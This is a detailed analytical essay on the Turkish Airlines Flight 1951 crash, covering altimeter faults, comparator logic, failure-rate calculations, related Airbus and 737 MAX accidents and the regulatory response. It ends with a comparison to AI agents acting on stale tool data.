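Dekker also considered whether the crew had stopped working together properly. He used a method that Nevile and Walker (2005) had applied to the voice recording from an Australian crash, looking for pilots who talked over each other, failed to answer or kept correcting a colleague. He found little of this on Flight 1951 beyond what is normal between an instructor and his student. This makes a hostile or intimidating atmosphere unlikely, but it does not show that the crew shared information well, since they never discussed what the altimeter failure might mean.

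The two accounts differ on when the thrust levers were fully forward during the recovery. Dekker's timeline puts this no later than 10:25:52, about four seconds after the stick shaker started, while the Board's later reconstruction puts it at 10:25:56. Boeing estimated that each second of delay lost 50 feet, so the difference amounts to about 200 feet. The later time supports the Board's finding, which Turkish Airlines disputed, that the crew did not carry out the procedure correctly. However, Dekker has a good explanation for the first part of the delay, which is that the crew expected to be able to move the levers by hand and were surprised again when the autothrottle pulled them back.

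Dekker's evidence explains well why a competent crew did not recognise the fault in the first 70 seconds, but only partly explains why nobody looked at the speed in the next 24 seconds. The Board's evidence shows that the crew could have avoided the crash by following ordinary procedures. It does not show that other crews would reliably do better in the same cockpit, which Boeing had assumed in 2004 when it judged that pilots would intervene in time.

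The dispute became public again in January 2020, after regulators had grounded a newer model, the Boeing 737 MAX. Chris Hamby reported in The New York Times that the Dutch investigators had left out or played down criticism of Boeing in their final report. He wrote that they did so after Boeing and American safety officials objected that some of the pilots' mistakes had not been emphasized enough. All the parties had received the Board's draft and commented on it.

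The final report alone does not show how much those comments changed it, but it does contain serious criticism of Boeing. The Board called the autothrottle's design unsafe and wrote that Boeing should have recognised a safety problem in 2004. It also adopted Dekker's description of the accident as an automation surprise, and supported it with three of the government studies he had used. After the crash, Boeing reminded pilots to monitor their speed and altitude. Dekker called such a reminder "hardly credible" as the only defence against a design in which a single failure could have this effect, but the Board did not repeat that judgement in its opening summary. The charge that the investigators played down some criticism is therefore plausible, but they included the central criticism of the design.

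## Would comparing the two altimeters have prevented the crash?

Comparing the two radio altimeters would almost certainly have prevented the crash. From 2006, Boeing delivered new 737s with software that includes a comparator, which should keep the autothrottle out of its landing mode, retard flare, if the left and right altimeters differ by more than 20 feet. When Flight 1951 began its final descent, the left altimeter read -8 feet and the right one about 1,950 feet, a difference nearly a hundred times the limit. With the comparator, the autothrottle would have stayed in its speed mode and added thrust once the aircraft had slowed to 144 knots.

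The accident aircraft could not use this software. The comparator was part of a Rockwell Collins system, but the aircraft had a Smiths autothrottle, and neither company's software runs on the other's computers. About 1,200 aircraft had the Smiths autothrottle.

### How much the comparator protects

The comparator also limits how early a smaller error can start the landing mode. Suppose the right altimeter correctly gives a height of h feet, while the left one gives a false height of x feet. The mode can start only if

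x < 27 and |h − x| ≤ 20

The true height h can therefore be at most x + 20, which is less than 47 feet. Since the mode normally starts just below 27 feet, one false height can start it at most 20 feet too early. If the left altimeter were stuck at -8 feet, the mode would not start until the aircraft was 12 feet above the runway, later than normal.

If the right-hand altimeter is the faulty one, the comparator stops the autothrottle from reducing thrust during a real landing, because the two heights disagree. The pilot then has to pull the thrust levers back by hand, which is a small problem compared with idle thrust at 2,000 feet.

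The comparator protected only the autothrottle and did not correct the altimeter's faulty reading. With it, the crew of Flight 1951 would still have heard the landing gear horn, seen -8 feet on the captain's display and been unable to engage the left autopilot.

### What the tests found

The Dutch Safety Board tested the comparator software in the cockpit simulator that it also used to reproduce the accident. The comparator worked as designed, but a false height could still start the landing mode when both autopilots were engaged. One autopilot computer then acts as the master, and in the test it commanded a flare, as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The autothrottle responded by entering its landing mode, although the two altimeters disagreed, because the comparator did not cover the route by which the false height had reached the autothrottle.

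This could not have happened on Flight 1951, because only the right autopilot was engaged and it had the correct height. But the crew had tried to engage both autopilots, so the comparator would have given less protection on the approach they had planned than on the one they flew.

The tests also showed that the comparator controlled only the start of the landing mode, so a disagreement between the altimeters did not end the mode once it was on. In the test with both autopilots, the mode stayed on while the left altimeter read less than 27 feet. A pilot could still end it with the button for abandoning a landing, which worked in all the software the investigators tested.

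The newer software had another weakness. Contrary to its design, the Rockwell Collins autothrottle could start the landing mode using a height labelled "non computed data". The Board called this an unsafe condition.

| Autothrottle software | Ignores "non computed data" | Compares the altimeters | When one false height started the landing mode in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiths, as on Flight 1951 | Yes | No | When its label was "normal" |
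| Rockwell Collins without a comparator | No | No | With either label |
| Rockwell Collins with a comparator | No | Yes | Through the flare command, with both autopilots engaged |

An aircraft with the earlier Rockwell Collins software was therefore more vulnerable to faulty altimeter readings than the one that crashed. For example, when someone held tools near the antennas, the altimeter gave a reading of -8 feet. The Smiths autothrottle would have ignored that reading, but the earlier Rockwell Collins software could have acted on it.

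### Two sources or three

Comparing two sources can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. If the left radio altimeter reads -8 feet and the right reads 1,950 feet, the aircraft could be in the air with a faulty left altimeter or on the ground with a faulty right one. The pilots of Flight 1951 could have told which was true, but only from other information, such as the pressure altimeters or the distance to the runway.

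The pilots have to make this judgement when some of the 737's other instruments disagree. According to *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*, an article about a later incident by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, an amber message appears if the left and right speeds differ by more than 5 knots, or the pressure altitudes by more than 200 feet, for at least five seconds. The message makes no sound and does not identify the faulty side.

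Two healthy instruments rarely agree exactly, so a very tight limit on the difference between their readings would cause false alarms. Loosening the limit would let larger errors through. Requiring the difference to exceed the limit for several seconds filters out brief disturbances, but it also delays the response to a real fault.

With three sources, a computer can reject the one that differs from the other two. With a third radio altimeter, the computer on Flight 1951 would have rejected the false height. A pressure altimeter could have served the same purpose, although it does not measure height above the ground directly. Schiphol is close to sea level, so at a pressure altitude of about 2,000 feet the aircraft was clearly too high to be landing. A pressure altimeter also works differently, so the same fault is less likely to affect it.

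Detecting a disagreement between the altimeters helps only if the system can then respond safely. The autothrottle can do so by continuing to hold the selected speed. A safe response is harder to find for an autopilot making an automatic landing, because the aircraft loses speed if the autopilot raises the nose at 2,000 feet, but hits the ground hard if it fails to raise the nose near the runway. Disconnecting the autopilot, as happened in some of the Board's tests, is safe only if the pilots are ready to take over.

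### How often would both altimeters be wrong?

Boeing estimated 456 cases in 2008 in which one radio altimeter on a 737 gave a false height without a failure warning. The estimate covers 7.98 million flight hours by the 737 NG, the generation that includes the 737-800. Boeing also estimated 2,075 cases in which the display showed an error message or an altimeter did not work. By these figures, the other systems could recognise about four in five altimeter faults. The comparator is needed for the rest, which occur without a warning.

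If the false heights were split evenly between the left and right altimeters, the rate for each one was

456 ÷ (2 × 7,980,000) ≈ 0.000029 per hour

or about 2.9 in 100,000 hours. If errors in the two altimeters are independent, the chance that both occur in the same hour is this number multiplied by itself:

0.000029 × 0.000029 ≈ 0.0000000008

or about 8 in 10 billion. Aircraft designers must show that a failure with catastrophic consequences is extremely improbable, which in the Board's account of the certification rules means about one in a billion flight hours. Two independent altimeters just meet that target.

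The result changes greatly if the altimeters are subject to common-cause failures, in which a single cause makes supposedly independent sources wrong at the same time. Suppose 1 percent of each altimeter's errors come from something that affects both. Both altimeters would then be wrong about 0.01 × 0.000029 = 0.00000029 times per hour, or roughly 3 times in 10 million hours. That is around 350 times the figure for independent errors and 290 times the certification target. To meet the target, no more than about one error in 150,000 could have a shared cause.

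The 1 percent is an assumption, since the investigators did not estimate the real share. But a shared cause is plausible, because both sets of antennas are under the same fuselage, where moisture, ice or an interfering radio signal could reach them all. Turkish Airlines suspected moisture, and TNO considered interference, but neither could prove its explanation.

The other assumptions matter too:

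| Assumption about the false heights | Chance that both altimeters are wrong in the same hour |
|---|---|
| Independent, with nine in ten on the same side | 0.3 in a billion |
| Independent and evenly split | 0.8 in a billion |
| Independent and evenly split, but all on one aircraft in ten | 8 in a billion |
| Evenly split, with 1 percent sharing a cause | 290 in a billion |

The figure in the third row is higher because the error rate on the affected aircraft would be ten times the average. Two errors together would be a hundred times as likely on those aircraft, and ten times as likely across the fleet, because those aircraft make up a tenth of it.

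False heights did appear to cluster. The Board found 148 on the accident aircraft in 1,143 flights over ten months. If those flights lasted three hours on average, the aircraft had one false height every 23 hours, while Boeing estimated one every 17,500 hours for the fleet. The two figures come from different methods, and Boeing may have underestimated the fleet's rate, which would explain part of the gap. Recorded data from other airlines also contained several times as many false heights as their pilots had reported. But the left altimeter's computer on the accident aircraft had stored far more height errors than the right one. If most false heights on an aircraft come from one side, independent errors on the two sides are less likely to coincide.

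None of these figures is the chance of a crash. For the comparator to miss the fault, both altimeters would have to be wrong at the same moment, not just in the same hour. The left one would also have to show less than 27 feet, and the right one a similar height, while the aircraft was set up to land. Two unrelated errors would rarely meet all these conditions. A shared cause is more dangerous because it can make both altimeters wrong at once and in the same way.

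### Two frozen sensors against one

Water caused a common-cause failure of this kind on XL Airways Germany Flight 888T, an Airbus A320 that crashed off the French coast near Perpignan on 27 November 2008, killing all seven people aboard. An A320 has three vane sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Its computers use this angle to stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft. According to *Information Sheet I*, a summary from the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving during the cruise and stayed in the same position for the rest of the flight.

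Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water entered two of them and froze at about 32,000 feet. *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*, Albright's commentary reproducing the French investigators' findings, gives the frozen readings as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, while the Flight Safety Foundation gives 3.7 for the second. By either account, both readings were normal for cruising flight, and because they were almost identical, the monitoring system did not warn the crew.

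The airline was about to return the aircraft to its owner, and the crew wanted to check that the stall protection worked. They did this at about 3,000 feet, although Airbus specified 14,000 feet. The captain let the speed fall and waited for the computers to intervene. But the frozen sensors kept giving an angle of about 4 degrees, and the protection never started. At 99 knots, a stall warning sounded, which showed that sensor 3 was working. The captain applied full thrust, but the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal tail fully nose-up. He lost control, and the recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

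The German accident investigation bureau's *Interim Report* (BFU, 2015), on an Airbus A321 with the same kind of failure, explains how the voting works. The computers average the three angles and reject any source whose angle is too far from the average. As long as they accept sources 1 and 2, they use only those two in further calculations.

This rule works well when one sensor is wrong, but not when two are wrong in the same way. If two sensors are frozen at 4 degrees and the third correctly gives 16, the average is 8. The frozen readings are 4 degrees from the average and the correct one is 8 degrees from it. The correct reading is always twice as far from the average as the frozen ones, so as the gap between them grows, the computers reject the correct sensor first.

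This happened on the A321 that had taken off from Bilbao in November 2014. Sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5 degrees, and the computers later rejected the source with the correct reading. For Flight 888T, the findings Albright reproduces do not include such a rejection. But if the A320 followed the same rule, sensor 3 could not have started the protection while the computers accepted the other two.

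On Flight 888T the fault disabled a protection that the crew needed, but on the A321 the same fault triggered one when it was not needed. The A321's protection activates at a lower angle of attack when the aircraft flies faster. As the aircraft accelerated during the climb, the limit fell to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading. The computers lowered the nose, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the captain stopped the descent by pulling his control stick fully back.

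The crew then had to hold the stick back for almost an hour. At one point they switched off the data unit connected to the correct sensor, which made no difference. Technicians on the ground looked at all three angles and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. When the crew switched off unit 2, the computers changed to a mode without this protection, and the aircraft flew normally again. Airbus later told crews to respond to this failure by switching off two of the three units, which turns the protection off.

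A different kind of comparison did detect the fault on Flight 888T. The aircraft calculated its weight once from the angle of attack and again from its takeoff weight minus the fuel used. The frozen sensors made the two results disagree, so a cockpit display showed the message "CHECK GW" (gross weight). The crew did not notice it. Like the speed brake light on Flight 1951, the message was caused by a sensor fault but warned about something else.

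### A false value that passed the filter

On Qantas Flight 72, only one of three data sources was wrong, but the computers still acted on it. The Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 when it twice pitched down without any command from the pilots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), traced this to one of the aircraft's three air data units, which supply values such as speed, altitude and angle of attack. Unit 1 began to send brief false values, called spikes, while the other two worked normally.

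The flight control computers compared the angle of attack from all three units and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either differed significantly from the other values, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead of the current readings. This protected the aircraft from a single short spike, but if another spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, a false angle could reach the calculations that controlled the aircraft.

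The first pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The captain pulled back on his control stick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed safely.

As on Flight 1951, the computers received false readings marked as valid. Unit 1 marked some of its other data as invalid, but not the false angles of attack. The ATSB found that the unit had probably combined the value of one measurement with the label of another, so the computers could, for example, receive an altitude as an angle of attack. The unit's built-in tests did not cover this type of error, and the investigators could not determine what had triggered it.

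The ATSB knew of only three cases of this failure in 128 million hours of operation, but two involved the same unit. The average failure rate would therefore have been a poor estimate of the risk on that aircraft.

The flaw in the filter had affected an aircraft's flight path once in 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 36 per billion hours. That is well above the target for a catastrophic failure, although a rate based on one event is very uncertain. The ATSB classified the effect as "hazardous", a less severe category with a less strict target, and concluded that the rate was acceptable under the rules. Airbus had reviewed, simulated and tested the flight control system in the early 1990s without finding the flaw.

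Airbus later redesigned the calculation so that false data from any one of the three units can no longer affect it, according to the ATSB's short notice *Safety issue* (2011). That corrects the fault on Qantas 72, but protection against one faulty source would not have prevented the crash of Flight 888T, where two sensors had frozen at almost the same angle.

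## Was the fault known, and what changed after the crash?

Boeing, several airlines and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies Boeing's aircraft, knew long before the crash that the 737's radio altimeters could give false heights. By 2004 Boeing also knew that a false height could start the autothrottle's landing mode far above the runway, but it judged that this was not a safety problem. The airlines treated the altimeter faults as a maintenance problem.

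### Eight years of complaints

According to the Dutch Safety Board, Turkish Airlines first complained to Boeing in 2001 that its 737-800s had shown fluctuating and negative heights, including -8 feet, along with false landing gear warnings and autopilots that disconnected. In mid-2002 the airline raised the problem in a forum Boeing ran for operators, where other airlines described the same faults. The forum dropped the subject that December with the problem unsolved. Boeing did add a faulty radio altimeter to its troubleshooting manual as a possible cause of false landing gear warnings.

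Turkish Airlines suspected that moisture was corroding the antennas. It sent Boeing recorded flight data and returned some antennas for testing, but nobody found a cause. In April 2004 it began fitting gaskets to keep moisture out, and the accident aircraft got them in October 2008. False height readings became slightly less common across the fleet but did not stop. Two weeks before the crash, the airline started wrapping the antenna connectors.

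The airline's maintenance records list 235 altimeter faults on 52 aircraft between January 2008 and February 2009, an average of 4.5 per aircraft. The accident aircraft had 16. Mechanics usually replaced parts, moved them to another position to see if the fault moved too, or reset the system. They had little reason to look further when a computer had passed its self-test. The altimeter computers stored errors in memory, but the Board found no sign that the airline had read the memories of those on the accident aircraft during those fourteen months.

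### What pilots did not report

The 148 false heights on the accident aircraft amount to about one for every eight flights, but its pilots reported only a few. Some were above 2,500 feet, so the display did not show them. Others had no noticeable effect, and pilots generally wrote a report only when a false height seriously disturbed the flight.

Crews did not always report even serious disturbances. Those whose autothrottle went into landing mode too early on the approaches to Heathrow and Damascus wrote nothing in the aircraft's technical log. They explained that the fault could not be reproduced on the ground or had not returned on the next flight. A week after the crash, the Dutch Safety Board (2009) announced that the flight recorder covered eight flights and that the same problem had occurred twice before. A log entry might only have led to another reset, but the crew of Flight 1951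 could have learned from it that the false height reading affected the thrust.

The airline's flight safety department received 550 reports from pilots in 2008. None mentioned the radio altimeters, false landing gear warnings or an early "RETARD". The airline had recorded the false heights in its flight data but did not use those data as a main source for maintenance.

Boeing therefore saw only part of the problem. It received about 13,000 reports a year on the 737 NG, and gave the Board these figures for false heights that had affected the automatic flight system:

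| Year | Flight hours (millions) | Reports of an effect on the automatic flight system | Reports of the landing mode starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2001 | 5.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2002 | 3.3 | 5 | 0 |
| 2003 | 3.9 | 8 | 5 |
| 2004 | 4.8 | 4 | 0 |
| 2005 | 5.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 2006 | 6.3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2007 | 7.3 | 8 | 0 |
| 2008 | 8.0 | 15 | 2 |
| 2009, to 6 July | Not available | 9 | 5 |

In its discussion of failure rates, the Board gives twelve cases between 1999 and 2008 in which the landing mode started. Boeing's yearly figures show seven for that period, and the total reaches twelve only if the five from 2009 are included. Some of those five may have been reported because the crash had drawn attention to the problem.

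### Boeing's review in 2004

Boeing's Safety Review Board, which decides whether a reported problem needs correcting, discussed two of the 2003 cases in June 2004. In both, the altimeter had given a height of -7 or -8 feet and the autothrottle had entered its landing mode, once at 2,100 feet and once at 1,200 feet. Boeing routinely invites an FAA representative to observe these meetings.

After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that this was not a safety problem. As far as the Dutch Safety Board could determine, it had three reasons:

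- The event was very unlikely to happen below 500 feet.
- Radio altimeters become more accurate near the ground.
- Pilots had enough warnings and indications to intervene in time.

The first reason does not account for how long the landing mode can last. On Flight 1951 it started at about 2,000 feet and was still on when the aircraft passed 500 feet, flying too slowly. So a false height that appears high up is dangerous if it persists. On the approach to Heathrow, the false height did first appear at 500 feet, but one case is weak evidence of how often this happens.

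The second reason applies to an altimeter that is working properly, but not to one that measures the wrong signal, as happened when investigators produced direct coupling at Boeing.

That left the pilots as the main protection, and their record was good. According to the summary issued with the Dutch Safety Board's (2010) final report, crews had dealt with every similar altimeter problem before Flight 1951. The unreported cases at Heathrow and Damascus also support Boeing's position on this point. But when Boeing made its decision, it had only five reports of the landing mode starting too early. Even if one crew in ten failed to recover, the chance of five safe outcomes in a row would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

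A comparison with the certification target makes the weakness clearer. Seven reported cases in 44.1 million flight hours, the total for 1999 to 2008, is a rate of

7 ÷ 44,100,000 ≈ 0.00000016 per hour

or about 160 in a billion. The target for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion. To meet it, crews could fail to recover in no more than one case out of 160, and unreported cases would make the requirement stricter. Nobody could have established such reliability from a handful of events.

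The Board calculated that the reported rate was well below the level that would have required Boeing to act. But it questioned the usual method of dividing failures by all flight hours, because a false height can start the landing mode only during an approach. If an aircraft is vulnerable for five minutes of a three-hour flight, the rate during those minutes is 36 times the average. Averaging over the whole flight can therefore make a fault on approach look rarer than it is, although the expected number of accidents is the same either way.

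In June 2005 another Boeing board reviewed the incident in which a 737-800 had raised its nose for landing at 2,400 feet. It again found no safety problem, but recommended changing the altimeter's software to make false signals less likely. The Dutch Safety Board accepted that more reports from airlines could have led Boeing to analyse the problem again, but held that Boeing had enough information in 2004 to recognise the danger.

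### A warning that applied only before takeoff

In January 2004, five months before that year's review, Boeing responded to an airline's question about using the autopilot with a failed radio altimeter by adding an instruction to its Dispatch Deviation Guide. Mechanics and pilots consult this guide when an aircraft is due to leave with something broken. Under the instruction, if a radio altimeter was not working before departure, pilots were not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for the approach and landing.

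The instruction did not cover an altimeter that failed in flight. On 4 March 2009 the Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing to consider extending it to such failures. Boeing declined to add it to the Quick Reference Handbook, which contains the checklists for faults in flight. It gave three reasons, one of which was that no alert would tell pilots when to start such a checklist.

One argument was that an aircraft that departs with a broken altimeter needs different precautions from one that loses an altimeter in flight. The first has no backup if its other altimeter fails, but the second still has a working altimeter, so switching off its autothrottle would give up a working system unnecessarily. This is a good argument when the failure is announced, but when the left altimeter fails silently, the autothrottle never switches to the backup.

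The other was complexity. The effects depended on which altimeter was wrong and which software the aircraft had, and pilots could not tell the software versions apart, so a complete checklist would be difficult to write. But a short instruction to control the thrust by hand would have been enough to prevent this particular danger, whichever version was installed.

The lack of an alert is Boeing's strongest reason, but it only partly applies to Flight 1951, because the safety pilot recognised a radio altimeter failure without one. The crew had no information that the failure could affect the thrust. The Board suggested that Boeing could have told pilots this in 2004 through an operations manual bulletin, which it usually uses to explain unexpected behaviour in an aircraft's systems. Boeing could not explain why it had not done so.

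### Who had the comparator

Although Boeing had found no safety problem, it included the comparator in a general software update and installed it in new aircraft from 2006. That year it also told airlines how to get the software for aircraft already in service, but neither the FAA nor any other authority required them to install it.

The update worked only with the Rockwell Collins system, which Boeing had introduced in 2003, so the roughly 1,200 older aircraft with a Smiths autothrottle needed separate new software. Turkish Airlines had 26 aircraft of each kind, and only the last twelve delivered came with a comparator. Its maintenance staff told investigators that they did not know the difference between the two groups.

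### What regulators required

On 2 March 2009, five days after the crash, Boeing's Safety Review Board concluded that the fault was a safety issue after all. The first measures were aimed at pilots. Boeing described the fault to airlines and told crews to monitor their instruments carefully, and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) repeated this advice in April. In December the FAA called for training to cover the effects of false height readings. Turkish Airlines added stall recovery to its regular simulator training and began monitoring recorded flight data for faults.

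Changes to the aircraft took much longer. The FAA can require them through an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition. It first proposed one for the Rockwell Collins aircraft in September 2010, in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Model 737–600, –700, –700C, –800, and –900* (2010), which cites "a number of instances in service" in which one altimeter had caused an early loss of thrust. The final order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2012), gave airlines three months from 27 November 2012, until four years after the crash, to check the software and replace unsafe versions.

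The order also replaced one from 2005 that had required a different software update. According to the Dutch Safety Board, the only version the FAA made mandatory in those years was P1.1, which had no comparator. Airlines could therefore have followed every FAA order before the crash and still had aircraft vulnerable to this fault.

Owners of the older aircraft had to wait even longer. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2014), a proposal published that March, states that their autothrottle computers had no comparator and could respond to a single false height. The final order from the FAA (2014) took effect on 23 September and allowed 36 months to replace the computers or have them modified. The last deadline was in September 2017, more than eight and a half years after the crash.

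| Autothrottle | US aircraft affected | FAA's first proposal | Deadline for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockwell Collins | 207 | September 2010 | February 2013 |
| Smiths | 497 | March 2014 | September 2017 |

The delay seems more likely to have come from the older computer, which had been out of production for over ten years, than from cost. Boeing was still investigating in 2009 whether a comparator could be added, and published its instructions for the change only in November 2013. The FAA estimated one hour of work per aircraft, or $85, though for the older aircraft this left out the price of the computer or its modification. A member of the public objected that airlines would have to pay for the upgrade and asked for more time, but the FAA kept both its estimate and its deadline.

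The FAA's orders do not name Flight 1951, but AVweb's *FAA Proposes 737 Autothrottle AD*, citing The Wall Street Journal, traces the proposal for the older aircraft to the crash. A later FAA order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2021), dealt with a separate fault in following the glide slope and prohibited airlines from installing P1.1 and four other software versions.

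These orders carried out much of the Dutch Safety Board's recommendation to correct the autothrottle's response to false heights. But the Board had found that a false height could still start the landing mode when both autopilots were engaged, despite the comparator. The FAA does not mention this case in its orders, so they do not show whether the new software prevents it.

The Board also wanted Boeing, the FAA and EASA to assess an audible low-speed warning and make it mandatory if it proved effective. In its plan *Design* (2023), the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership between the US government and the aviation industry, asks airlines to add low-speed alerts to existing aircraft. CAST closed the first part of the plan, due in March 2015, and set a December 2023 deadline for the second. The plan is progress towards what the Board wanted, but it is weaker than a legal requirement.

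Other systems on the 737 continued to depend on the radio altimeters. In 2022 the FAA warned that signals from new 5G mobile networks could interfere with them. The agency found that the interference could, in any weather, affect several systems that use altimeter data, and that the effects might not be evident until the aircraft was very low (Aviation Today, 2022). The warning covered an estimated 2,442 US aircraft. A comparator offers less protection against this interference, because the same signal could disturb both altimeters.

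### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, a newer version of the 737, had a similar weakness in a different system. Its larger engines, mounted further forward, make the nose rise more easily at a high angle of attack. To counter this, Boeing added MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moves the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS originally used only one on each flight.

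Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew countered it more than twenty times before losing control. Another crew had experienced the same fault in the aircraft the day before. They stopped MCAS by cutting electrical power to the motor that moves the tail, but left this out of their written report, as the Heathrow and Damascus crews had left out the early landing mode.

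After that crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard, after its left sensor also gave a false angle. The crew cut the power to the tail motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was central to the crash, but argued that the investigators had given too little attention to the crew's actions in their report.

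The inquiries also criticised Boeing's assumptions about pilots. As in 2004, Boeing relied on pilots to make up for a single faulty sensor. It expected crews to recognise an unwanted MCAS command and counter it within seconds, yet it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. According to a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator years earlier and had judged the result catastrophic.

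| | Flight 1951 | The 737 MAX crashes |
|---|---|---|
| False reading | A height of -8 feet | An angle of attack that was much too high |
| Second sensor | Correct, but not used by the autothrottle | Correct, but not used by MCAS |
| Automatic response | Kept the thrust at idle | Pushed the nose down repeatedly |
| Effect at first | Looked like a normal approach | Made the aircraft hard to control, amid several warnings |
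| How pilots could stop it | Disconnect the autothrottle and add thrust | Cut power to the tail motor |

Boeing's confidence that pilots would intervene proved misplaced in all three crashes, for two different reasons. The crew of Flight 1951 could have corrected the speed easily, but the fault was easy to miss and they did not notice it in time. The crews in the two MAX crashes knew at once that something was wrong, but they had to work out what it was while MCAS kept acting against them, and the effects were too hard to manage.

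In the redesign that the FAA approved in November 2020, the flight control computers compare the readings from both sensors and disable MCAS if the readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS also acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. These limits give some protection even if both sensors are wrong in the same way, which a comparison cannot detect. EASA also wanted a third source, and Boeing agreed to develop one that calculates the angle from other flight data.

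Regulators grounded the MAX for about twenty months and required the new software on each aircraft before it could carry passengers again. By contrast, the older 737s had kept flying after Flight 1951 while their owners waited for a comparator.

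## How is an AI agent like the autothrottle, and how is it not?

An AI agent and the autothrottle on Flight 1951 both choose actions from readings, with no direct access to the world itself, so a failure that gives no warning can lead either one to take the wrong action. But an agent has ways to catch the error that the autothrottle lacked. It has general knowledge, keeps a record of what it has read, and can check other sources.

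### The agent's loop

The language model at the centre of an agent works from a text that developers call the context. It holds the agent's instructions, the user's request and everything that has happened so far. From this text the model produces the next action, often a call to a tool. A program around the model runs the tool and adds the output to the context, and the model chooses again:

```
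context = instructions + request

repeat:
    action = the model's choice, given the context
    if the action is a tool call:
        output = the result of running the tool
        add the action and the output to the context
    else:
        send the answer to the user and stop
```

*Represented but Not Used* (2026), a study of how agents make a series of decisions, describes the same cycle, in which each new observation becomes part of the history on which the agent bases its next decision.

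Suppose a shop uses an agent to keep printer paper in stock. Every Friday evening, the agent checks the stock and orders 400 boxes if fewer than 50 are left. The supplier does not accept cancellations. This week the manager has already bought 400 boxes separately, and they arrived on Friday afternoon, so the shop has 412. But the inventory tool answers from a cache, a stored copy that speeds up replies, and the copy dates from noon. The agent receives this:

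```
{"item": "printer paper", "boxes": 12}
```

Since 12 is less than 50, the agent calls the ordering tool and orders 400 unwanted boxes. It could have searched the delivery records, which showed the afternoon's arrival, but its instructions did not include that step.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, a study of how agents handle faulty tools, lists this kind of fault, an outdated cached value, among the problems that operators face. An agent can also act on an old figure when the tool works correctly. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) describes agents that ignore the time between messages, rely on an earlier reading and skip a tool call they need. The stock agent would do this if it read the count at noon for another task and reused it in the evening.

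### Matching the parts

| Flight 1951 | The stock agent |
|---|---|
| Left radio altimeter | Inventory tool |
| -8 feet at a true height of about 1,950 feet | 12 boxes when there are 412 |
| Validity label "normal" | Output without an error message |
| Landing mode starts below 27 feet | Order if fewer than 50 boxes are left |
| Thrust levers move to idle | An order that nobody can cancel |
| Right altimeter, which the autothrottle did not use | Delivery records, which the agent did not search |
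| "RETARD", which also appears in an ordinary descent | "Paper reordered", which also follows a correct order |

AI agents have a close counterpart to the altimeter's validity label. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool mark its result as an error when, for example, a service fails or an input is out of range. The model can then read the error message and try something else. According to *package protocol*, documentation for programmers who use the standard in Go, a result without this marker counts as successful. A missing marker therefore has the same effect as the altimeter's "normal" label.

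A tool's developer can also specify the form of its output, such as a whole number of boxes, and software can check that each result has that form. A count of 12 passes this check, just as -8 feet was within the range that the altimeter could send.

Some reported failures never reach the model. The Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for developers, distinguishes errors that occur while a tool is running, which the model reads, from errors in the exchange of messages, which the surrounding program has to handle.

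An example in the June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol shows a file marked with the time it was last changed. If the stock count had a similar timestamp, the agent could work out that the figure was several hours old. But the timestamp is optional, and it helps only if the developer supplies it and the model takes it into account.

The comparison is weaker for the action itself. A pilot could end the landing mode with a button, and the mode did little harm in the first minute. An agent's order, bank transfer or deletion may be final as soon as the call succeeds, leaving people no time to step in. However, the stock agent can wait before it acts. Whereas an aircraft at idle thrust keeps slowing down while its crew investigates, the paper stays on the shelf while the agent searches the delivery records.

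### What the agent can do that the autothrottle could not

The autothrottle had no rule for checking whether a height made sense. A language model has learned what is usual from a vast amount of text, so it may recognise a count of 12 million boxes as a mistake. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents false outputs from search engines, other models and programs. The agents accepted plausible errors more often than absurd or very large ones, though they accepted some of each.

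This knowledge helps least when the agent most needs the tool. The agent can't know from its training how many boxes one particular shop has in stock this Friday, and 12 is a plausible count. The agent's own records could even seem to confirm it. If last Friday's count was 110 and the shop sells about 100 boxes a week, the agent should expect about 10. The idle thrust on Flight 1951 went unnoticed for a similar reason. For about a minute, the crew expected the engines to be at idle.

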